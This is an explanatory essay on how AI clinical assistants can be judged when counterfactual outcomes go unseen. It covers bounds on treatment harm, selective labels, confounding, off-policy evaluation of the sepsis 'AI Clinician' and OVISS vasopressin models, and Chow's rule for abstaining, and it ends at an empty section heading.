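# How an AI clinical assistant should act when its advice cannot be tested counterfactually

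## Why the outcome of the other choice is never seen

An AI clinical assistant is software that gives a clinician a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation for a particular patient. Some of this advice is tested later, when the biopsy comes back or the fever breaks, but some leads to a decision after which nobody can find out whether the advice was good.

A surgeon treating a torn artery in the leg can try to restore the blood supply or can amputate. Amputation is final, but Yao, Diao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Predicting amputation using machine learning* that delaying it to save the limb can raise the risk of illness and death. *Predicting the Outcome of Limb Revascularization in Patients With Lower-extremity Arterial Trauma* (2020) presents a statistical model that uses ten facts available when the surgeon first examines the wound to estimate the probability that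 restoring the blood flow will fail. If that probability is high and the surgeon amputates, no scan or follow-up visit can show whether the leg would have survived, because the leg is gone.

Statisticians describe the surgeon's position by giving each patient two potential outcomes, one for each choice. Y(1) is what happens to this patient with the treatment, and Y(0) is what happens to the same patient without it. The treatment's effect on this patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Only the outcome of the surgeon's choice can be observed and recorded. The other is the counterfactual outcome, what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the impossibility of observing both the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". More data does not ease this problem, because each new patient also has one outcome that is never observed.

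### What a test or a trial can settle

Diagnosis mostly escapes the problem. If an assistant reads a mammogram as cancer, a biopsy can confirm or refute the reading, and the tumour was there or was not there whatever anybody decided to do about it. The answer exists; someone only has to look. (Whether someone looks turns out to matter a good deal, as the heart patients below show.)

Advice about treatment concerns two possible outcomes for each patient, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it, and a randomised trial can estimate the average effect. Researchers assign treatment at random, so the treated and untreated groups otherwise differ only by chance. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, or E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. Calculating the left side directly would require both outcomes for every patient, but the right side requires only the average outcome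 with treatment, which the treated group provides, and the average without it, which the untreated group provides.

The same identity shows the limit of a trial, because no term on its right side pairs the two outcomes of one person. Clinicians tend to forget this. In the essay *The Unknowable After*, the cardiologist Pendyal (2025) objects that doctors apply the average effect among thousands of research subjects to an individual patient. One of Pendyal's patients turned down an ablation, a procedure that burns away heart cells causing an irregular rhythm. The patient seems to be doing fine, but Pendyal still wonders what would have happened if she had said yes.

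### Two populations that no trial can tell apart

Suppose that in a large trial 70% of treated patients survive and 50% of untreated patients do. Each patient would either live or die with treatment, and either live or die without it, so there are four kinds of patient. Here are two ways to divide a population of 100 among them.

| Kind of patient | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50 | 20 |
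| Saved by the treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 30 |
| Dies either way | 30 | 0 |
| **Survivors if everyone gets the treatment** | 70 | 70 |
| **Survivors if nobody gets it** | 50 | 50 |

The treatment never harms anyone in population A, but it kills three in ten patients in population B. A perfect trial, with unlimited patients and no dropouts, would find the same survival rates in both populations, 70% with the treatment and 50% without it.

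The trial shows that the treatment saves 20 more patients than it kills, but not how many it kills. Call that number k. Fifty patients would survive untreated, so 50 − k survive either way. Thirty would die if treated, so 30 − k die either way. The treatment saves the remaining k + 20. These counts are possible for any k from 0 to 30, and populations A and B are the two ends of that range. *A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) sorts the patients of a real trial, of a drug for severe sepsis in 1,690 people, into the same four kinds and notes the same subtraction of the number killed from the number saved.

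Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves general limits on the share of patients whom a treatment harms. The lower limit is the untreated survival rate minus the treated one, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it, whichever is smaller. In the example, the share harmed is between 0% and 30%. Even infinite data of the same kind cannot narrow this range, except in the unusual case where the outcome under one of the choices is certain. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive equivalent limits, which put the share saved in the example between 20% and 50%.

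Knowing more about the patients can tighten the limits. Suppose a blood marker identified exactly the 30 people in population B whom the treatment kills. Researchers who measured it would see the harm, because everyone with the marker would survive untreated and die if treated. Real markers are seldom so accurate, but any characteristic that separates patients who respond differently can help. Mueller and Pearl argue in *Personalized decision making* that records of what patients chose outside the trial can sometimes tighten the limits too.

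Dawid and Senn say the difference between A and B does not matter to the person choosing, and call the opposite view "dangerously misguided". A clinician who knows only the two survival rates should treat in both A and B, because 70 survivors are better than 50. Any rule that uses the same information and treats fewer people will lose lives. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) adds that trying to minimise the number harmed instead can rank three or more treatments in a circle. For example, there might be three equally common kinds of patient. The first lives longest on drug X, then Y, then Z. For the second the order is Y, Z, X, and for the third it is Z, X, Y. Moving everyone from X to Y shortens two lives in three, and so does moving everyone from Y to Z or from Z back to X.

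Dawid and Senn are right about the choice between treating everyone and treating no one. But Kallus has a point in refusing to call a treatment harmless because its average effect is good. In the example, the missing number determines how many lives a better assistant could save and whether the treatment caused a patient's death. In population A, even perfect knowledge of each patient would save no more than the 70 who survive when everyone is treated, while in population B it would save all 100. A treated patient who dies in population A would have died anyway, whereas every death among treated patients in population B is caused by the treatment. A family cannot learn from the trial whether the advice killed their father, because the trial does not show which population he came from.

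### Outcomes that depend on who gets tested

Every patient discussed so far has had at least one recorded outcome, but often there is none. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are recorded only for patients who had a certain test or treatment. *Machine Learning in Predicting Wound Healing and Limb Salvage Outcomes* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that forecast limb survival after surgeons restore the blood flow. Such models can learn only from legs that somebody tried to save. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decision-making the system is supposed to improve.

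Missing outcomes can make a model's estimates less precise or even reverse them. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from emergency department electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) whether a patient would get a stent or bypass within ten days. That label exists only for patients whose doctors sent them for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. There were 2,437 such visits, compared with 65,854 in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

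Among the catheterised patients, the models did well. Given one patient who went on to a stent or bypass and one who did not, they gave the first a higher score 74% to 77% of the time. For the untested patients, the team had to use a substitute outcome, serious heart events within 30 days. The models gave the higher score to the patient who had such an event only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance.

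Schubert and colleagues attribute this result to how doctors choose whom to test. Doctors send someone with an unremarkable ECG for catheterisation when something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood test, and patients chosen that way often do have the disease. An unremarkable ECG is therefore associated with disease among tested patients, but the association disappears or reverses among untested ones. The substitute outcome captures missed disease only roughly, but this cannot fully explain the result. A model that the team trained on fully blocked arteries, which do leave traces on the ECG, could still rank the same untested patients when judged against the same substitute, ordering 71% of pairs correctly.

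In a simulation, the team could fix the problem by reweighting patients according to their true chances of getting the test, but not by reweighting on the model's inputs alone. In a real hospital, those chances depend partly on what the doctor saw but didn't write down. These unrecorded observations are also the main obstacle to estimating treatment effects from past records.

Ending life support hides outcomes in a similar way. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. They had to class the outcomes of 1,429 as unknowable because a limit on treatment or another terminal event came before any recovery could show.

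### Why irreversibility makes it worse

An irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo if it proves wrong. Besides causing a permanent loss, it prevents the patient from ever trying the other option.

For many ordinary treatments, a patient can try both options. Someone with migraine can take one drug this month and another next month, then compare them. Holland explains that this works only if the response to each option does not depend on when the patient tries it, and trying one option does not change the response to the other. Migraine drugs meet these conditions closely enough for the comparison to be useful, but amputation does not because it cannot be undone.

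Less dramatic procedures can also permanently alter the body. Pendyal observes that a coronary stent does this and commits the patient to long-term medication. American doctors implant well over half a million stents a year.

Choosing not to treat can be as final as treating. In Sensible Medicine's *Friday Reflection 43*, a physician describes a man who was found to have cancer at 88. A cure was possible but required major surgery and chemotherapy, and he declined with strong guidance from the physician. Two years later he was in a hospice, free of pain and pleased to have a visitor. The physician thought this was a good way to approach the end of life, but also worried that the decision had been wrong. With treatment, the man might have been at home and free of cancer, or the treatment might have killed him. The physician adds that doctors never second-guess a decision when things go well,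 though the other outcome is just as unseen then.

Waiting is an option between acting and refusing, and its value depends on which choices remain available afterward. *A Decision Rule for Determining the Optimal Transplant Listing Window* (Delaney, 2021) examines when to put certain heart patients on a transplant list. A transplant cannot be reversed and its result is uncertain beforehand, so a doctor who waits may learn something that changes the choice. But the patient may meanwhile become too ill for the operation, in which case the decision to wait cannot be reversed either.

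### Kinds of assistant and the choices they have

One of the three kinds of assistant that recur in the evidence is the risk score, which gives the probability of some event, as the limb model does. *From algorithms to action* explains that this probability holds only if doctors go on treating patients as they always have. It is easy to misread as a statement about what treatment would achieve. If surgeons in the past gave up early on a certain kind of wound, the score will show a high risk of amputation for that wound, whether or not they could have saved the legs.

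A treatment recommender compares the options and picks one. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, describe how to build such a system and try it on patients with heart failure and kidney injury. They aim for recommendations that would improve average outcomes over current practice, which a trial can check. They say they do not expect to find the true effect for each patient.

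A large language model is an AI system trained on text that answers questions in ordinary language. It can produce a diagnosis, a probability or a whole treatment plan, but the plan is hard to evaluate. *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* compared treatment plans from the model GPT-5.5 with those of a hospital's team of specialists, and found closer agreement on standard drug treatment than on surgery. Such agreement shows how closely the model's plans matched what clinicians chose, but not whether the patients would have done better under the plan that nobody followed.

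Each of these systems can do something other than recommend:

- It can state its doubt, by giving a range or a probability along with the advice.
- It can abstain, giving no answer on a case or on part of it.
- It can defer, passing the decision to the clinician with or without the information it holds. Gutman and colleagues suggest this where the plausible range for a treatment's effect runs from harm to benefit.
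- It can suggest waiting, or ask for a missing fact. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives language models that option and compares them with models that can only decide or abstain, for which abstaining ends the case and brings no new evidence.

Stated doubt is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 20% of the cases given a 20% probability should turn out that way. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The limb model ranked them very well, but its calibration slope on American data was 1.96, where the ideal is 1, a sign that it stated high risks too low and low risks too high. Measuring calibration also requires observed outcomes, and Shen and colleagues note that ordinary calibration is undefined for the 1,429 cardiac-arrest patients whose recovery nobody could observe.

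Clinicians can also err through automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when their own evidence should have led them elsewhere, or missing something the machine did not flag. A surgeon who sees a warm foot with a good pulse but amputates because the score was high shows automation bias, even if the leg could not have been saved.

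## What records of past treatment can show about a recommendation

A randomised trial can estimate a treatment's effect without showing how each patient would have done on the alternative, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Many decisions that an AI clinical assistant might advise on have never been tested in such a trial, so developers turn to hospital records, which show what treatment each patient got and what happened afterwards. These records are harder to interpret because doctors chose the treatments for a reason rather than at random.

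Imagine 1,000 patients with a condition on which surgeons can operate. Half of the cases are severe. Surgeons operate on 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 30% die with surgery and 40% without it. Among mild cases, 10% die with surgery and 5% without it. Surgery therefore helps severe patients and harms mild ones, and the records look like this:

| | Had surgery | Died | No surgery | Died |
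|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| Mild | 100 | 10 | 400 | 20 |
| **All** | 500 | 130 (26%) | 500 | 60 (12%) |

In the bottom row, patients who had surgery died at more than twice the rate of those who did not. Yet 20% of patients would die if surgeons operated on everyone, compared with 22.5% if they operated on no one. The death rate is higher among surgical patients because surgeons mostly operate on people who were already more likely to die. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises when something (here, severity) affects both which treatment patients get and how they fare.

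### Three assumptions

Records can stand in for the missing outcomes if three assumptions hold: consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the recommended treatment would have produced in that patient. It fails when the records use one name for different treatments. "Surgery" might mean a planned operation by a specialist or an emergency operation by a tired trainee, and the pooled death rate does not give the risk of either. Gutman and colleagues add that one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. This condition fails when two patients need the last intensive care bed, because treating one there keeps the other out.

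No unmeasured confounding means that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and that little of this reaches the record in usable form. One of their examples is undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the recognition of a severe infection, and therefore the antibiotics, and also makes the patient's condition more dangerous.

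Overlap is the assumption that every kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment. If surgeons had operated on every severe case, nobody could learn from the records how severe patients fare without surgery. The assumption fails wherever doctors would never consider one of the treatments for some kind of patient.

Analysts can check overlap by counting patients, but they cannot check for unmeasured confounding because the test would need the missing outcomes. Gutman and colleagues therefore separate statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as more patients enter the data, from causal uncertainty, which does not. Only recording more of what doctors knew can reduce causal uncertainty. With a million patients instead of 1,000, the bottom row of the table would have a tiny margin of error but would be just as misleading.

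Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known case of doctors being misled by records. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes how the Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. Women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease in the observational study, but researchers stopped the hormone treatment early in the trial because the women taking it had more heart disease. Hormone prescriptions then fell by 80%.

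### Reweighting the patients who match

Suppose an assistant recommends surgery only for severe cases. Off-policy evaluation estimates how such a treatment rule, or "policy", would have performed, using records of patients whose treatments were chosen in another way. A common method keeps the patients whose treatment matched the rule and gives each of them extra weight to stand in for similar patients who were treated differently.

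The rule's recommendation matches the treatment given to 400 severe patients who had surgery, of whom 120 died, and 400 mild patients who did not, of whom 20 died. Each of these 800 patients had an 80% chance of getting the treatment they got, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. The 140 deaths therefore count as 175 among 1,000 patients, a death rate of 17.5%. This is correct because, under the rule, half the patients would face a 30% risk of death and the other half a 5% risk. Under the surgeons' actual choices 19% died, so the rule would save 15 lives per 1,000 patients.

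In general, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / eᵢ

where n is the number of patients in the records and the sum runs over those whose treatment matched the rule. Yᵢ is 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and eᵢ is the chance that someone with the same recorded facts would get the treatment that patient i got.

If severity is missing from the records, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of surgery, so each matching patient counts as two. The estimated death rate is then 26% for always operating and 12% for never operating. An assistant trained on these records would advise against surgery for every patient and predict a death rate of 12%. If surgeons followed this advice, 22.5% of their patients would die, compared with 19% before the assistant was installed. The arithmetic is the same as before, and no one could detect the error from the remaining data.

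### Bounds without assumptions about how doctors choose

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski worked out how much records of past treatment can show without assuming anything about why patients got one treatment or the other. His method fills in the missing outcomes, those patients would have had under the other treatment, with the best possible values and then the worst.

Surgery would prevent at most 430 deaths, if all 370 patients who survived it would have died without it and all 60 who died without it would have survived with it. It would cause at most 570 deaths, if it killed all 130 patients who died after it and would have killed all 440 who survived without it. Operating on everyone instead of no one therefore changes the death rate by between −43 and +57 percentage points. The true change in the example is −2.5 points.

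This range is always 100 points wide. Every patient belongs to exactly one of those four groups, so the two counts, here 430 and 570, add up to 1,000 whatever the records contain. Neither count can be negative, so the range always includes zero. Records alone can therefore never establish that a treatment helps on average, and Namkoong and colleagues call bounds of this kind too conservative to show which of two actions is better.

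The same method gives a narrower range for a rule that stays close to what doctors already do. Surgeons treated 800 patients as the "severe cases only" rule recommends, and 140 of them died. The other 200 might all live or all die under the rule, so its death rate lies between 14% and 34%. The range is 20 points wide because surgeons treated 20% of patients differently from the rule. Even this range is too wide to show whether the rule would lower the existing death rate of 19%.

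### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis falls between trusting the records completely and assuming nothing. The analyst supposes that unrecorded facts influenced treatment, but only up to a stated limit, and works out every result compatible with that limit. Kallus and Zhou express the limit as an odds ratio, here called Γ (gamma). If Γ is 1, the records contain everything that matters. If Γ is 2, a patient's true odds of getting a treatment may be anywhere from half to twice the odds the records suggest.

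When the records omit severity, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of surgery. With Γ at 2, the true chance can lie anywhere between one-third and two-thirds. Surgeons therefore operated on between one-third and two-thirds of the patients who would die if they had surgery. Since 130 patients died after surgery, that whole group numbers between 195 and 390 of the 1,000 patients, so the death rate if everyone had surgery would be between 19.5% and 39%. By the same reasoning, the 60 deaths without surgery imply a death rate between 9% and 18% if nobody had surgery.

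| Γ | True chance of surgery | Deaths if all have surgery | Deaths if none do | Effect of surgery, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 12% | +14 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 19.5% to 39% | 9% to 18% | +1.5 to +30 |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | 16% to 54% | 7.5% to 30% | −14 to +46 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 13% to 63% | 6% to 56% | −43 to +57 |

With Γ at 2, surgery still appears to cause deaths on average, although it actually prevents them. This false conclusion holds until Γ reaches about 2.2. Severity influenced surgeons' decisions more strongly than that. Of the 225 patients who would die without surgery, surgeons left only 60 (27%) without it, which corresponds to a Γ of 2.75. An analyst who stopped at 2 would have wrongly reported a robust finding that surgery causes deaths. Analysts cannot determine the right limit for Γ from the records, so it has to come from people who know how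 surgeons decide.

Kallus and Zhou use these ranges to choose treatments as well as to judge them. Their method starts from a baseline, such as the standard of care, and looks for the treatment rule with the largest guaranteed improvement within the limit. If no rule is sure to improve on the baseline, the method keeps the baseline. If the baseline had been surgery for everyone, the method would have abandoned surgery with Γ at 2 and kept it with Γ at 4. In a case study they built from the hormone data, ordinary methods learned rules that did harm, while theirs could improve on the baseline.

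Unrecorded facts cause larger errors when doctors make a new decision every few hours, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. Namkoong and colleagues show that the error can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. If unrecorded facts distort each weight by 10%, the combined weight over 18 decisions can be wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁸, or about 5.6. Namkoong and colleagues get usefully narrow ranges only by assuming that unrecorded facts affect a single decision, such as whether to start antibiotics on arrival.

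### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presents the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. The longest course of treatment the system covers is three days, with one decision every four hours, or eighteen in all.

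They started from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, cut each stay into four-hour blocks and described every block by 48 facts, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 "states", each a collection of patients who looked alike. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors made 25 possible actions. (One dose level could cover several different drugs, which strains the consistency assumption.)

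For each state and action, the team then counted how often patients moved to each of the other states. Survival to 90 days scored 100 points, and death scored minus 100. From these counts, the program calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected score. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. Such programs usually learn by trying actions, but this one had only the records.

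To keep the advice close to real practice, the team ignored actions that occurred fewer than five times. They also excluded patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to keep them alive.

To score the result, they extended the reweighting method to sequences of decisions. For each four-hour block, they divided the chance that the rule would pick the dose the patient got by the chance that doctors would pick it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay. If the rule allows only one dose per state, a single mismatch makes the weight zero and removes the patient from the estimate. The team avoided this by letting the rule pick its preferred dose 99% of the time and any of the others 1% of the time. A mismatch then makes the patient's weight roughly 2,000 times smaller instead of zero.

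The AI Clinician's developers built 500 versions of the model, kept the one with the best lower confidence limit, and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' treatment had a median score of 56.9, and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. Converted into death rates, this difference would mean preventing well over half of all deaths. The developers themselves reported that every attempt to reduce sepsis deaths with a new treatment in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

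On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones.

### Twenty-five patients

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that, in the published results, a rule of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. Taken at face value, this would mean that intensive care units should stop treating low blood pressure in sepsis.

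Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that only patients who received neither treatment can match a rule that gives neither, and those patients are the healthiest. Komorowski and colleagues denied that the AI Clinician gained from the same effect, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their explanation of the odd score is right, but it also implies that the method can rank a useless rule above real doctors. The reply does not resolve the broader worry of Jeter and colleagues that when a rule departs from what doctors did in the hardest cases, those patients and their deaths count for almost nothing in its score.

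Other parts of the critique are weaker. Jeter and colleagues re-created the system and showed a patient for whom it recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. But they used a different model and far fewer patients, and Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected to drawing conclusions from one hand-picked case. The objection to summarizing data in four-hour blocks does apply to the original system. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one block, the summary may show a vasopressor given at normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four hours was coarse.

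*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reported the most damaging numbers before the AI Clinician was published. It described a very similar model built from the same Boston database, and three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote it. Of 3,855 patients set aside for testing, on average only 25 had received what the learned rule recommended from start to finish. These patients were not typical, as they stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a rule that always picked the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

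Such small numbers are almost inevitable when treatment involves a long sequence of decisions. If doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the advice at each of 13 separate decisions, only one patient in 8,192 would match throughout. Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician by pointing out that in 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions agreed with the recommended one. That is evidence of overlap for a single decision, but it is little evidence of overlap across a three-day course of treatment.

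Gottesman and colleagues also present a result that weakens the argument that advice is good because patients do best when their doses match it. They plotted deaths against the difference between the dose given and the dose recommended for three rules, which were their learned rule, one that chose doses at random, and one that never recommended treatment. For all three, deaths were lowest where treatment matched the rule. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so patients who got far more than a rule's modest dose tend to die more often even if the rule is poor.

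They also found that learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program rated the untried alternative more highly. This is a dangerous failure of overlap. The advice was also unstable. When the team sorted the same patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the new models agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

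Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses for patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the system still had no prospective evaluation. In that study, intensive care clinicians were shown the system's advice in a simulation.

A trial has since tested the general direction of the advice. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid and later vasopressors. Over the next 90 days, the median patient in each group spent 76 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of patients assigned to less fluid and 5.0% of those assigned to more. The trial shows that simply moving every patient in the AI Clinician's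 preferred direction brings no large benefit. It does not refute advice tailored to each patient, because some patients may gain while others lose, leaving an average effect of zero.

### Vasopressin, a narrower question

Doctors usually treat septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine first, but they differ over when to add a second one, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a study known as OVISS, applied reinforcement learning to this decision. Its model chose each hour whether to start vasopressin. The team trained it on 3,608 patients in five Californian hospitals and tested it on other patients from those hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

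In those other hospitals, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose care matched the recommendation had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Matches are far easier to find for a yes-or-no choice than for 25 combinations of doses. But at least 56% of these patients never received a drug that the model would have recommended for them, so the rule differs greatly from ordinary practice. Gottesman and colleagues had advised researchers to stay close to practice, because researchers can use past data to test only what doctors have tried.

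The OVISS team looked hard for hidden confounding. For instance, they repeated the analysis to see whether the treatment was associated with deaths falling in odd or even time blocks. The treatment could not plausibly affect this, so an association would have been a warning that something other than the drug was influencing the results.

They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, give it as 1.46, meaning that a factor associated with both vasopressin and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the entire finding. Because death was common among these patients, the calculation uses the square root of the odds ratio as an approximate risk ratio, 0.90. Its inverse, R, is 1.11, and R + √(R(R − 1)) is 1.46.

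The threshold of 1.46 is fairly low. In the surgery example, severity multiplied the chance of surgery by four and the risk of death without surgery by eight. Murray and colleagues name several factors that the OVISS data lacked, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection, and either of these might plausibly reach 1.46.

They raise two further objections. The model lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a reduction in norepinephrine, so many small improvements could outweigh a death in its score. The simple rules that the study used for comparison also started vasopressin late, for example when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Guidelines suggest 0.25 to 0.5, so a lower threshold would have made the comparison fairer. Vasopressin's estimated effect was more modest in earlier randomised trials. Their pooled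 relative risk of death was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04 that includes no effect.

Critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician, in *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the developers plan to use the model in real clinical settings.

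A randomised trial called VASSPR tests part of the idea. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two strategies, starting with one chosen at random. Clinicians started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. With the planned enrolment of about 2,050 patients, the trial would probably detect a fall in 28-day deaths from 33% to 27.6%. BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists July 31, 2026 as the primary completion date.

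VASSPR can show whether starting early, as the OVISS model tends to recommend, is better on average, but not whether the model recommends the right time for each patient. Testing that would take a trial that randomly assigns which patients' doctors see the model's recommendations.

### What an assistant may claim

In the surgery records with severity included, where reweighting gave the right answer, 30% of severe patients died with surgery and 40% without it, so an assistant recommends surgery for a severe case. But the same records could arise if surgery made no difference. In that case, 160 of the 500 severe patients would die with or without surgery. If surgeons partly sensed which ones and operated on 75% of them, compared with 82% of the other 340, there would still be 120 deaths among the 400 patients who had surgery and 40 among the 100 who did not. A Γ of only 1.33 is enough to account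 for the apparent benefit.

The assistant can truthfully report those death rates and the numbers of patients behind them. It can add that surgery appears to lower the risk, provided that surgeons had no important reasons for their choices beyond what the records contain. It can also say that a slight unrecorded preference could explain the whole difference. It should not tell the surgeon that an operation will cut this patient's risk from 40% to 30%. It also should not present a confidence interval for the estimate as if it covered all the uncertainty, because an ordinary interval covers only statistical uncertainty.

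For a course of treatment with many steps, the clinician also needs to know how many past patients received the whole course. Twenty-five atypical patients are too few to justify calling it "optimal". Gottesman and colleagues suggest using such models more modestly, to compare treatments that doctors already give to similar patients and to find small changes that deserve a trial. An assistant could present its advice as one of the options in current use, along with the estimated difference between them and the amount of hidden bias that would reverse it. If the records include almost no comparable patients who had the treatment, the assistant should say that the records give no basis for a recommendation.

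## When to recommend, wait or hand the decision over

Records can contain too little evidence to support a recommendation, but the assistant cannot determine from them how much certainty is enough. That depends on how much harm would come from a wrong answer or from not answering. In 1970, Chow published the standard rule for weighing these harms.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and passing the case to someone else has a loss of c. An assistant that is right with probability p has an average loss of 1 − p if it answers, which is lower than c when p is greater than 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. When asked whether a lump is cancer, it would answer yes if the probability of cancer is above 80%, answer no if it is below 20%, and pass the case on otherwise.

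Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) that the rule does not need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. They train one classifier to answer yes only above 80% and another to answer yes above 20%. The system abstains when the two disagree.

The confidence threshold for recommending rises if the penalty for a wrong answer is greater than 1. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the threshold as one minus the ratio of the penalty for deferring to the penalty for an error. Wrong advice to amputate might have a penalty of 10. If the penalty for deferring is still 0.2, the assistant would have to be 98% sure before recommending amputation.

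The rule also assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate. An assistant that states 85% but is right only 70% of the time will answer, with an average loss of 0.3, when deferring would have limited the loss to 0.2. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule does poorly when the probabilities are far off.

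Here are 100 diagnostic cases, sorted by how sure a well-calibrated assistant is. The last column shows how many a clinician would get wrong without the assistant.

| Assistant's confidence | Cases | Assistant's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 50 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 1 |
| 65% | 20 | 7 | 8 |
| **All** | 100 | 12 | 13 |

If the assistant answers every case, 12% of its answers are wrong. With a threshold of 80% it answers 80 cases and gets 5 wrong, about 6%. With a threshold of 95% it answers only 50, and 4% are wrong. Answering only the cases that meet a threshold is called selective prediction, and the share of cases answered is called coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots the trade-off as a curve by moving the threshold from 0 to 1 and recording the coverage and error rate at each step. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in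 Video Question Answering* (2026) describes an early result with neural networks from 2017. Geifman and El-Yaniv got the error rate on a standard set of photographs down to 2% by answering 60% of them, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five.

Choosing a threshold from the curve requires a value for c. If each deferral counts as 0.2 errors, the total is 12 with no deferral, 9 with the 80% threshold (5 errors plus 20 deferrals) and 12 with the 95% threshold.

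### Learning to defer

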